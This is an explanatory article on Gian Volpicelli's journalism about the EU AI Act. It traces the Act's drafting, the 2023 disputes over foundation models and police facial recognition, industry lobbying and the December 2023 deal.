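# Gian Volpicelli's reporting on the EU AI Act and European AI politics

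## Volpicelli's career and the law he covered

Gian Volpicelli is a technology journalist from Rome who reports for Bloomberg News in Brussels. He previously worked for the magazine WIRED and for Politico Europe. His time at Politico and Bloomberg overlaps with the making of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Volpicelli joined Politico in 2022, while the EU's governments and its Parliament were still working out their positions on it. The law entered into force in August 2024, the same month that news of his move to Bloomberg came out.

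### From WIRED to Bloomberg

Volpicelli has master's degrees from Luiss Guido Carli University and City, University of London. Early in his career, he interned at the Center for Investigative Journalism, freelanced for Vice, and worked at The Post Internazionale, an Italian news outlet, at different times as US correspondent, London correspondent, columnist, book reviewer and editor (Roush, 2022, *Volpicelli hired by Politico to cover tech in Europe*).

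Volpicelli joined WIRED as a contributing editor in 2017 and later became a senior editor. In that role he co-edited the magazine's Start section and handled stories on cryptocurrency, technology regulation and digital politics, according to the OECD's speaker biography, *Gian Volpicelli*. His first book, *Cryptocurrency*, a WIRED guide to the history and ideas behind digital money, came out in July 2021. His last post at the magazine was senior writer. Ahmed's *Volpicelli to cover intersection of tech and society for Wired* lists the beat as cryptocurrency, politics, regulation and other topics where technology and society meet, without mentioning AI.

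It is hard to establish how much he wrote about AI at WIRED. His publisher's biography, Penguin's *Gian Volpicelli*, lists dark web assassination markets, Bitcoin mining, killer drones and the regulation of artificial intelligence among his subjects, but does not tie any of them to a particular employer. He covered the first for WIRED UK in December 2018, in an article listed in Longform's *Gian Volpicelli*, an entry in a catalogue of long magazine articles. The article was about websites that offer hitmen for hire, all of them scams, although some of the people concerned died anyway. Searches by topic found no openly readable WIRED article of his on drones or AI. His work on AI regulation may therefore come mostly from his later jobs, since the biography postdates his move to Bloomberg.

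In August 2022, Politico Europe hired Volpicelli to cover technology. He worked there through 2023, the decisive year for the AI Act, and wrote about ChatGPT, facial recognition and the final negotiations. In 2024, Bloomberg hired him to cover European technology (Roush, 2024, *Bloomberg hires Volpicelli to cover Europe tech*).

At Bloomberg, Volpicelli has covered the AI Act, including the pressure to delay it, as one part of a wide beat. His author page at Bloomberg Government shows six recent stories, dated from December 2025 to March 2026, none of which mentions AI in its headline. Three are about the EU's dealings with Elon Musk's social network X. The others cover a theft of Commission data from an Amazon cloud account, higher advertising fees at Meta, and a plan by cryptocurrency enthusiasts to build a city in Zanzibar.

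### What the AI Act regulates

The Commission's first argument for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. Someone who has lost a job or a public benefit because of one may therefore be unable to tell whether they were treated unfairly. The Commission believes older laws give some protection, but not enough.

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, the highest of which is "unacceptable" and banned. The guide lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, added by later amendments, covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child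 sexual abuse material and takes effect in December 2026.

High risk is the next level down. Companies may sell and use these systems but must meet strict requirements. The Commission's examples include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, exam scoring, credit scoring and the AI safety components of surgical robots. Below that come limited risk and then minimal or no risk. The Commission places most AI systems in these two lower levels.

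The risk level depends on the use, so one technology can fall into two levels. Emotion recognition is illegal at work and in schools, but it also appears in the Commission's list of high-risk systems. Remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, is similarly divided. The ban covers real-time police use in public places, with some exceptions. Much of the argument over the Act was about where to draw these lines, and a few words of drafting could determine whether a police practice was banned.

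Rules based on how AI is used were hard to apply to models with no particular use. The model behind ChatGPT can draft a letter or screen a job applicant, and its developer may not know which task a customer has in mind. The Act now calls such models general-purpose AI models and gives their providers separate duties. In 2023 most people in the debate called them foundation models. Euractiv (2023), a news site that follows EU policy, said the rise of ChatGPT had disrupted the negotiations.

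### How three institutions wrote it

The Commission drafts EU laws but cannot pass them. The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate and vote. The Parliament and the Council each settled their own version of the text first.

The governments agreed on their common position in December 2022. Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act* records immediate criticism, including the European Consumer Organisation's complaint that governments had watered down the criteria for calling a system high-risk and had done too little about companies' use of facial recognition in public areas. Parliament adopted its position in 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* from the IAPP, an association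 of privacy professionals. The vote set the text that Parliament's negotiators would take into talks with the other two institutions, but the Act was not yet law.

Those talks are called the trilogue, and a small team represents each institution. Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania led Parliament's team as rapporteurs, the members who lead its work on a bill. National governments take turns representing the Council, and Spain did so in late 2023 and Belgium in early 2024. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) identifies Benifei, Tudorache, Carme Artigas for Spain and Commissioner Thierry Breton as the main figures at the December 2023 agreement.

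Between the politicians' occasional sessions, officials hold technical meetings to work through the text and reduce the number of open points. Any they can't settle go back to the politicians. On 27 November 2023, for example, negotiators parted without progress on foundation models, nine days before the next political session, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. They were also under time pressure because they wanted to finish before Parliament broke up for the 2024 elections, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) explained.

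A deal reached in the trilogue is only provisional. Officials then write the full legal text, including the recitals, which are introductory passages that guide its interpretation. The governments and Parliament must each approve the text.

### Reporting on closed talks

Reporters don't attend trilogues, so what the public learns while one is under way comes largely from leaked documents, officials who speak anonymously, and politicians who speak on the record. Readers have different things to check with each kind of source.

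A leaked document is the most reliable of the three, particularly when several newsrooms obtain it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models. Euractiv obtained a copy and called it a "non-paper", Brussels jargon for a text that governments circulate without official status. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* also drew on a document its reporters had seen, apparently the same one. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the paper was circulated on Saturday 18 November. The three outlets agreed on who was behind the paper and roughly what it asked for, so a reader could be confident that it existed.

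Readers could be less sure of the exact terms, because they had them in summary. Euractiv wrote that the three governments wanted codes of conduct without an "initial" sanction regime, which meant penalties might come later. When the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, reposted the article, its own heading left out "initial", which implied there would be no penalties at all. A leaked draft also goes out of date, since it records what someone proposed on a certain day, and the people who pass it on may be hoping to stop the proposal.

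Accounts of what happened in a meeting are weaker evidence. Talks had broken down over the same issue earlier that November, and published accounts differ. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* places the breakdown in a technical committee of the Council on 9 November, and adds that Parliament's representatives "reportedly" ended the meeting two hours early. Verfassungsblog reports a deadlock in the trilogue on 10 November. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* refers to a Friday, which fits the 10th. Council committees are meetings of governments, so Parliament's representatives would not normally be there to end one, and the Tech Policy Press account probably combines two meetings. Readers can work that out from a calendar and some knowledge of procedure, but for who objected first, and how strongly,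 they have to rely on whoever described the meeting.

Motives are even harder to verify. IAPP reported the reason France and Germany gave, which was that the draft would hurt domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral. According to Tech Policy Press, the governments changed course under pressure from those companies. Anyone can check IAPP's account against ministers' public statements, but testing Tech Policy Press's causal claim would require evidence of who lobbied whom.

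Reporters get much of this detail from diplomats, who attend the Council's meetings and know how far each government might compromise. The diplomats ask for anonymity because they or their colleagues are still conducting the negotiations they describe. Readers usually learn only what kind of person is speaking, so they rely on the reporter to judge whether that person was in the room and what their government stood to gain from the story. Two articles that each cite an unnamed diplomat may also have the same source.

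When a politician is named, readers at least know whose side the speaker is on. Tudorache and Benifei discussed the deadlock at an IAPP congress in Brussels, where Tudorache sorted the open disputes into three "buckets", and anyone in the audience could confirm what they said. But both men were Parliament's negotiators and had good reason to present the obstacles as Parliament saw them.

The dependence on leaks continued after the December 2023 agreement. *Whatever it takes?*, a legal commentary written soon afterwards for Diritti Comparati, had to rely on a Commission question-and-answer page and a Parliament press release because the institutions were still keeping the agreed text secret. The Council completed a full draft on 22 December. Politico then reported that the rules on police facial recognition had changed during drafting, and Biometric Update relayed the story in *EU lawmaker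 AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack*. The lawmaker in the title, Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had followed the bill for her political group, called the final text an "attack on civil rights".

Outsiders could read Hahn's verdict for some weeks before they could read the clauses she was condemning. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* notes that the Council had published the whole provisional agreement by February 2024, which allowed anyone to compare the earlier reports with the text. Biometric Update credits the facial recognition story to Politico without naming a reporter, so that evidence is not enough to attribute it to Volpicelli.

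## ChatGPT, facial recognition and the Parliament's position in 2023

In March 2023 Politico published Volpicelli's article "ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI". Its text was not consulted, and everything below comes from other sources. People were still arguing in 2026 about whether ChatGPT upset the Commission's plan. Both sides agree that the plan had a gap, but they disagree about whether lawmakers had noticed it before ChatGPT arrived and how much of the law they then had to rethink.

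### A law built around uses

The argument that ChatGPT upset the plan is that the rules were designed for particular uses, while general-purpose models have no particular use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, find such models hard to place at any of the Act's risk levels, and Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, call the attempt "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

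The wording of the proposal supports them. In *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters report from spring 2023, Coulter and Mukherjee counted one use of the word "chatbot" in the proposal's 108 pages. Where the Commission mentioned AI-generated content, it mostly meant deepfakes (images or audio that impersonate real people). According to AFP's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (March 2023), the EU had to go "back to the drawing board". Members of Parliament then put off a committee vote planned for 26 April, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributes the delay to the new systems.

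Uuk (2026) rejects this account in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. He accepts that the proposal had a gap, but says that several organisations pointed it out in the public consultation of August 2021 and that the institutions then revised the bill step by step. In his view, ChatGPT only made the problem politically impossible to ignore. His title nearly reverses Volpicelli's, although he addresses critics of the EU in general and does not name Volpicelli. He also has a stake in the answer because he heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of new technologies. The institute gave one of the early warnings and pressed for the kind of rules he defends.

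### The warnings of 2021 and 2022

Uuk's claim has support beyond his own employer's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August 2021. Six days later, and more than fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) raised the same problem in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. They were academics, most of them at Cambridge, and they named GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. They wrote that if a company adapted a general language model to make legal or medical decisions, the proposal left it unclear whether the company or the model's developer would have to meet the requirements. They expected this to create loopholes and urged the Commission to deal with the matter "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also noted that the list of high-risk areas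 did not seem to cover digital assistants that give people financial, legal or medical advice, as chatbots can.

Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, proposed an exemption for general-purpose AI. Uuk is too generous when he credits it with floating the idea that such AI might need its own treatment. Under the compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), selling or using a general-purpose system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) adds that the exemption did not cover systems used in high-risk applications. Even with that limit, it would probably have left compliance to the businesses that adapted a model. ALLAI, a group that works on responsible AI, objected to this in a paper cited in the Future of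 Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), arguing that small firms might find it impossible to make someone else's model meet the high-risk requirements.

France took over the chair in 2022. Its May text, quoted in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), deleted the Slovenian article and placed some duties on providers of general-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk use. It also required providers to help companies further down the chain comply. In Parliament, Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), had also suggested in a draft committee opinion that the Act should cover such systems by default. In October, ten civil society organisations asked for duties on developers in an open letter, recorded in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

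OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, only six days before the EU governments adopted their common position on the AI Act, so ChatGPT can have had very little influence on the text. The Council of the EU's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) explains that some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems built into high-risk ones. An implementing act, a set of detailed rules adopted after the law itself, would specify how they would apply, based on a consultation and an impact assessment.

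### Parliament's change of mind

Parliament acted later and more quickly. In February 2023 Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI, which produces text or images, was "not going to be covered" in depth. He may still have intended some rules for the wider class of general-purpose systems. By mid-March, AFP reported, he and Benifei had shown colleagues a plan to put more obligations on these systems.

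Coulter and Mukherjee, who interviewed four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks, describe how a small group settled the main provisions in eleven days in April. On 17 April the two rapporteurs proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material they used to train their models. Voss wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission first, but the group thought this too restrictive for a young industry. Tudorache said afterwards that he was "positively surprised" by how easily they agreed.

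Two committees approved the compromise on 11 May, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. It defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. According to Parliament's press release, providers would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, meet design, information and environmental requirements, and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models such as GPT would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design their models not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used for training. The compromise did not ban ChatGPT or class it as high-risk, though Hahn, the German liberal, told Reuters that some people inside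 and outside Parliament had wanted one or the other.

"Back to the drawing board" describes only one part of the bill, the rules for foundation models. Members kept the Commission's levels of risk and its list of high-risk uses, and added to both. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, put the requirements for foundation models in separate articles from those for high-risk systems.

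But the record does not fit Uuk's picture of steady adaptation very well either. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told AFP that his organisation had recommended covering systems with a range of uses when work on the Act began. Officials had warnings like his for well over a year. The first response was an exemption, the second was a postponement, and the detailed duties came only after ChatGPT had become famous. Governments had already agreed to cover general-purpose models, so the Act would probably have covered them without ChatGPT, but later and with vaguer duties.

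### The case for and against live facial recognition

Volpicelli's article of 14 June 2023, the day the full Parliament voted on the bill, was about facial recognition. This dispute arose from the Commission's original text, not from ChatGPT, and concerned remote biometric identification in "real time", while people are still in front of the camera. Parliament's amendments count short delays as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the rules by waiting a little. They exclude one-to-one checks, which only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

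IAPP's comparison of the three institutions' positions shows wide differences on facial recognition. The Commission wanted to ban police from using it live in public places, except to find victims of crime and missing children, to prevent imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, or to locate people facing charges that carry at least three years in prison. The Council widened the exceptions. Parliament's committees removed them all and extended the ban to private companies. Their version still let police search recorded footage, but only to prosecute serious crimes and with a judge's permission.

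Supporters of exceptions argued that a total ban would put a principle above people's lives. In the debate on 13 June, Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, accused the other groups of refusing to use AI to protect children and stop terrorists. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's version "very balanced", according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'*. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reports that Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, also favoured strict limits with a few exceptions. Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales who by then worked for the firm Corsight, went further, saying that a ban "in all circumstances" protects known criminals and endangers innocent people (quoted in Jacques, 2023, *EU's landmark regulation of AI risks compromising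 public safety*). Parliament's text was narrower than such a ban because it allowed searches of recorded footage.

The main difficulty with the exceptions is that they limit whom the police may look for but not whom the cameras scan. To find one missing child in a crowd, a system has to check everybody in it. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), from a network of digital rights groups, reports that the EU's data protection supervisor had noted that police routinely cite terrorism and missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance. It adds that the Commission's draft would have allowed cameras on every street to look for crimes as minor as smuggling exotic plants. Amnesty International (2023) thought no safeguard could help, because no use of the technology could comply with human rights. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian socialist, expected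 the technology to fail at its purpose because people who wanted to hide would manage to, while innocent people would suffer.

Neither side offered much evidence. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member, said there was "not a single example" of live biometric surveillance preventing a terrorist attack, Biometric Update reported. If true, that weakens the case for one of the three exceptions, but it doesn't show whether live cameras help find missing children or wanted suspects. Didier, Lenaers and Porter cited no case of a child found or an attack stopped in the remarks that Agence Europe and Jacques reported. The two sides were mostly arguing about whether a rare benefit could justify scanning everyone, and better figures might not have settled that.

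### The EPP amendments and the vote

The EPP had already lost on this issue in the committee vote of 11 May. It had obtained the exception for recorded footage as part of a compromise, so other groups were surprised when it tabled new amendments the week before the full vote. These would have allowed live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, or detect criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. EDRi, which was campaigning against the amendments, cited press reports that the party wanted to please conservative voters before the 2024 elections.

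All of them failed. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) report in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that MEPs backed the full ban on live use by 335 votes to 235. They rejected, by 327 votes to 233, a separate EPP recital stating that the benefits to society and to children's safety could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. EDRi put the majorities on the biometric provisions at between 38 and 94. The recital's margin of 94 matches the top of that range, but the reported margin on the ban is 100, so the two sources may not have counted the same votes. Both describe a clear majority that was well short of overwhelming.

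Some of the ban's supporters also failed, by 27 votes, to extend it to systems that analyse people's behaviour, which France planned to use at the 2024 Paris Olympics. Parliament therefore passed the biometric rules exactly as the committees had written them.

Parliament then adopted the whole text by a much wider margin, 499 votes to 28. Biometric Update presented this as the vote for a full ban, which overstates the ban's support, because many EPP members voted for the bill after losing on facial recognition. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reports that Benifei said a very large majority of the group had backed it. He criticised the amendments, telling reporters, "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face."

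Talks with the governments began the same evening. Austria and Germany had openly disagreed with the Council's wide exceptions, but several other governments had said they would not accept a ban on biometric identification. The Irish government wanted to give facial recognition to the police, and Connolly (2023), in *ICCL welcomes AI Act vote in European Parliament*, called Parliament's text "a significant blow" to the idea.

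## The dispute over foundation models and the final deal

In June 2023, Parliament split over facial recognition but agreed fairly easily on rules for foundation models. That autumn, a dispute over those rules nearly kept the law from passing.

Four days after the dispute ended, Volpicelli explained it in an interview with Robertson (2023) in *What's actually happening with Europe's big AI law*, a Politico newsletter. He named two main points of conflict, foundation models and facial recognition by police. He thought members of Parliament had a political motive for regulating the models, since those seeking re-election in June 2024 could not tell voters that their bill left out ChatGPT. He said the governments' argument was economic, and that France, Germany and Italy in particular thought regulating the models would hamper innovation.

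### The breakdown and the three-country paper

By October the negotiators were considering a tiered system, with stricter duties for the most capable models. According to Verfassungsblog, Parliament and the Spanish presidency wanted "high-impact" models to be tested for weaknesses before release and audited by outsiders afterwards. On 10 November France and Germany, joined by Italy in some accounts, asked the others to drop this approach, and Parliament's team left the room. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told IAPP that he would have put the law's chances at 10% at most as they walked out, but was back to 50% by the following Wednesday.

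Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" of the three open issues. The other two were police use of biometric identification and the division of enforcement between national authorities and the EU. He thought the negotiators had to solve all three in parallel, so the dispute over models delayed the other two.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in the Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Under the terms reported by Agence Europe, developers would publish a data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of any bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. Reuters reported that the agreement was expected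 to speed up the negotiations, but its first effect was to harden Parliament's position.

*Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Voss as writing that "we cannot accept" the proposal. Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament wanted to put in the law. He belonged to the EPP, which had sought looser rules on facial recognition, so the resistance was not confined to the left.

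GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reports that another member told Politico, "This is a declaration of war", and also quotes the phrase "power grab" from Politico's coverage. It names neither the member nor the reporter, so there is no basis for crediting the story to Volpicelli. There is also no basis for crediting him with the leak of the three-country paper, which Don't Spy EU, a digital rights campaign, attributes only to Politico.

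The Commission then offered a compromise that avoided the term "foundation model" and required the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer thought this fell well short of what Parliament wanted and expected the talks to run into 2024. Outside the talks, AI experts signed an open letter asking governments to regulate AI instead of leaving it to companies (Davies, 2023).

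### Whether the risk lies in the model or its use

The three governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. The Commission's original proposal followed the same logic. According to Meyer, the governments' plan would, for example, have covered OpenAI's ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

They also objected to the cost of compliance. Some of the work is much the same for any developer, and Mistral, then a start-up with about twenty employees, had far fewer people to do it than Microsoft. In an open letter, 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founding adviser of Mistral, was one of the letter's initiators. He wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European large language models.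 If he was right, Europeans would still use such models but would have to buy them from American companies.

The tiers weakened this argument, since they would have put the heaviest duties on a few companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* cites an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that about ten providers would be in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Mistral would probably have escaped those duties at first. But France hoped it would catch up with the American companies, and it would then have faced the stricter rules too.

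European businesses also had interests on both sides. Far more of them buy models than build them, and buyers benefit when the developer has to test and document its product. Baracchi Bonvicini (2023) wrote in a Euronews opinion piece that the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, was among the bodies that had advised Europe's leaders to regulate foundation models.

Parliament's supporters wanted developers to bear the duties because a flaw in a model spreads to everything built on it. Verfassungsblog warned that the three-country plan would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of small firms, public agencies and other users. Gstrein and colleagues cite a study of 14 language models suggesting that many popular ones give biased answers to sensitive political questions. A small company that builds a school writing tool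 on such a model inherits the bias and usually can't inspect the training data to find its source.

They also doubted that voluntary codes would work. Stanford University researchers had compared existing models with Parliament's draft requirements and found that most providers did not comply, with especially low scores for disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. Because no law yet required compliance, the finding is weak evidence of how providers would have behaved under a code with sanctions, but it does suggest that they were disclosing little voluntarily. Amnesty International rejected the choice between innovation and regulation as a "false dichotomy" that tech companies had promoted for years.

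Most of the dispute was about whether risk arises in the model or in its use, and the answer depends on the harm. Whether software unfairly rejects a job applicant depends largely on how the employer uses it, and the Act's high-risk rules already covered that. Training a model on protected works or with large amounts of electricity has effects before anyone uses the model. A hidden security flaw is harder to classify because it does damage only in use, but the developer is usually best able to find and fix it. Google told governments that regulating the most advanced models was like examining how a car is produced instead of crash-testing it. But carmakers crash-test their cars before selling them, and Parliament wanted developers to do something similar with models. The governments' argument about cost was stronger than their argument about where the risk lies.

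### Lobbying by American and European firms

The fullest figures on lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU and thinks large technology companies undermined the Act. In *Byte by byte*, written while the talks were deadlocked, it counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI by 12 October, 185 of them with industry and trade associations.

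Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the corporate share of the Commission's meetings at 78%, while its earlier count implies 87%. It does not explain the difference, which may come from meetings late in the year or a different way of classifying them. Both figures show that companies had much more access than anyone else, but they do not measure what companies achieved with it. Of the 277 parliamentary meetings, 225 took place before the June vote, months before the three-country paper.

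According to minutes from March 2023 that the group obtained, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The three governments wrote something similar eight months later, but they may not have got the idea from Microsoft, because the Commission's first proposal took the same approach. By 13 October Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models instead. A few days later Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier altogether, so the large American firms did not all agree.

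Corporate Europe Observatory believes Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, "tipped the scales". Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers that the campaign group LobbyControl obtained, the company asked for rules on applications but not on models. Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company started.

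Some of the most direct evidence of influence comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, who joined Mistral at a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Polu wrote afterwards that for the first time he could "say something one week" and see the state announce something based on it the next, but he did not say there that the announcement concerned the AI Act. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an academic paper, nevertheless treats protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha as essentially the reason for the three governments' opposition.

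In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The two had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the Act had seen lobbying by the large American firms fade towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The overlap means Mistral had a commercial interest that negotiators may not have known about, but it doesn't show that Microsoft directed its lobbying, since Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

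Both European companies were content with the result. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", though he still objected to disclosing business secrets. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called it "fine" and credited "significant improvements on the finish line". Either the lobbying had worked, the earlier warnings had exaggerated the danger, or both.

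### What the deal decided

The final session began on 6 December and ended in a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December, after about 36 hours of talks. Politico's report on the deal carries Volpicelli's byline.

The negotiators kept two tiers of rules for models. According to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, all providers must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish detailed summaries of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity and report on energy efficiency.

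The test for systemic risk was still unclear when Robertson interviewed Volpicelli, who listed several proposed measures, including computing power, the number of business users and how well a system performs. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) describes the later text, which presumes a systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) but lets the Commission depart from that presumption in either direction. Genna, a lawyer, finds the underlying definition circular, because a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. He thinks this gives the Commission enough discretion to run an industrial policy.

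The Act places lighter duties on free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral, and that LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, also tried to influence the law. *Taxonomy to Regulation* argues that the exceptions make the Act less effective at reducing risk.

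The three governments lost on the principle, since model developers now have legal duties and can face fines, but they did better on the extent of those duties. Parliament had wanted every foundation model developer to assess risks to fundamental rights, but the deal limited risk assessment to the top tier. Corporate Europe Observatory noted in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the computing threshold. Codes also survived in another form, as codes of practice that providers can rely on to show compliance until European standards exist. Volpicelli thought the result "far better" for European developers than what Parliament and the Spanish presidency had first proposed.

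*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* examines whether the new rules depart from the Commission's original approach. For the top tier they clearly do, because a developer's duties depend on what the model can do, regardless of how customers use it. The older rules on uses still apply alongside these duties, in what *Comparative Global AI Regulation* calls "a parallel governance track".

Parliament gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition. Police may use it in public places if a judge has approved it beforehand and the use is limited in time and location. They may do so to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat, or to find someone suspected of a listed crime. The list, which ranges from terrorism and murder to environmental crime, replaced the Commission's general test of a three-year prison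 sentence. Police may search recorded footage only for a particular person convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

Parliament obtained the bans on face scraping and on emotion recognition at work and in schools. Amnesty International still thought that the lack of a full ban on facial recognition set "a devastating global precedent". It also criticised the failure to stop European companies from exporting systems that would be illegal in the EU. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe Advances its AI Act*, Bertuzzi pointed to an exemption for national security, which he attributed to countries like France that did not want to be constrained. He considered it much broader than the definition in the EU treaties, and it lets governments decide what national security covers.

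### The objections of four governments and the final votes

France treated the December deal as unfinished. Volpicelli told Robertson that the Spanish negotiators considered 99% of the text more or less agreed, while France, from Macron down, was responding with "a symphony of backlash". Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, called the deal merely a "step". On 15 December Germany, France, Italy and Poland said they would not sign off until they had seen the final text, according to Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023).

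Poland's position mattered because of the Council's voting rules. In November an analyst had told GZERO Media that France, Germany and Italy could form a blocking minority, but Genna writes that four states may be enough. Some governments discussed reopening the negotiations but decided against it, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024.

Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Slightly more members voted in favour than in June 2023, and abstentions fell by almost half. Ministers in the Council gave final approval on 21 May.

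Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's draft, criticised how the law was made. "Under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created", he told a Swiss newspaper in September 2025, as quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. The events of late 2023 support his point about time pressure. With the 2024 elections approaching, negotiators announced a deal before they had settled how to identify a model with systemic risk.

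### The March 2024 investigation

On 26 March 2024, thirteen days after Parliament's vote, Politico published *Can Anyone Control AI?* (Scott, Volpicelli and colleagues, 2024), an investigation of the worldwide contest over AI rules. Six reporters share the byline, which does not show who wrote which part. Politico also published the article as *US and EU don't agree on AI rules. Will China step in?* (2024).

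The reporters spoke to more than three dozen politicians, officials, executives and others, many of whom spoke anonymously. Their article describes a political fight that had gone on for a year "mostly in the shadows", and opens with the British government's AI summit of November 2023. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, promoted voluntary agreements with companies there, while Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, urged other countries to adopt binding rules like the EU's. Nick Clegg of Meta compared regulating AI to building a plane already in flight. Another version, Politico's *Inside global battle for AI* (2024), describes the same rivalry at a G7 meeting in Japan, where Commission vice-president Věra Jourová promoted the AI Act and the American diplomat Nathaniel Fick "had a rival pitch".

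The reporters also asked whether AI should be "limited to a handful of trusted companies" or open to everyone. Muffett quotes this passage in *Should Western Democracies ban the general public from learning about…*. EU negotiators had faced a version of that question when they decided how far to exempt open-source models.

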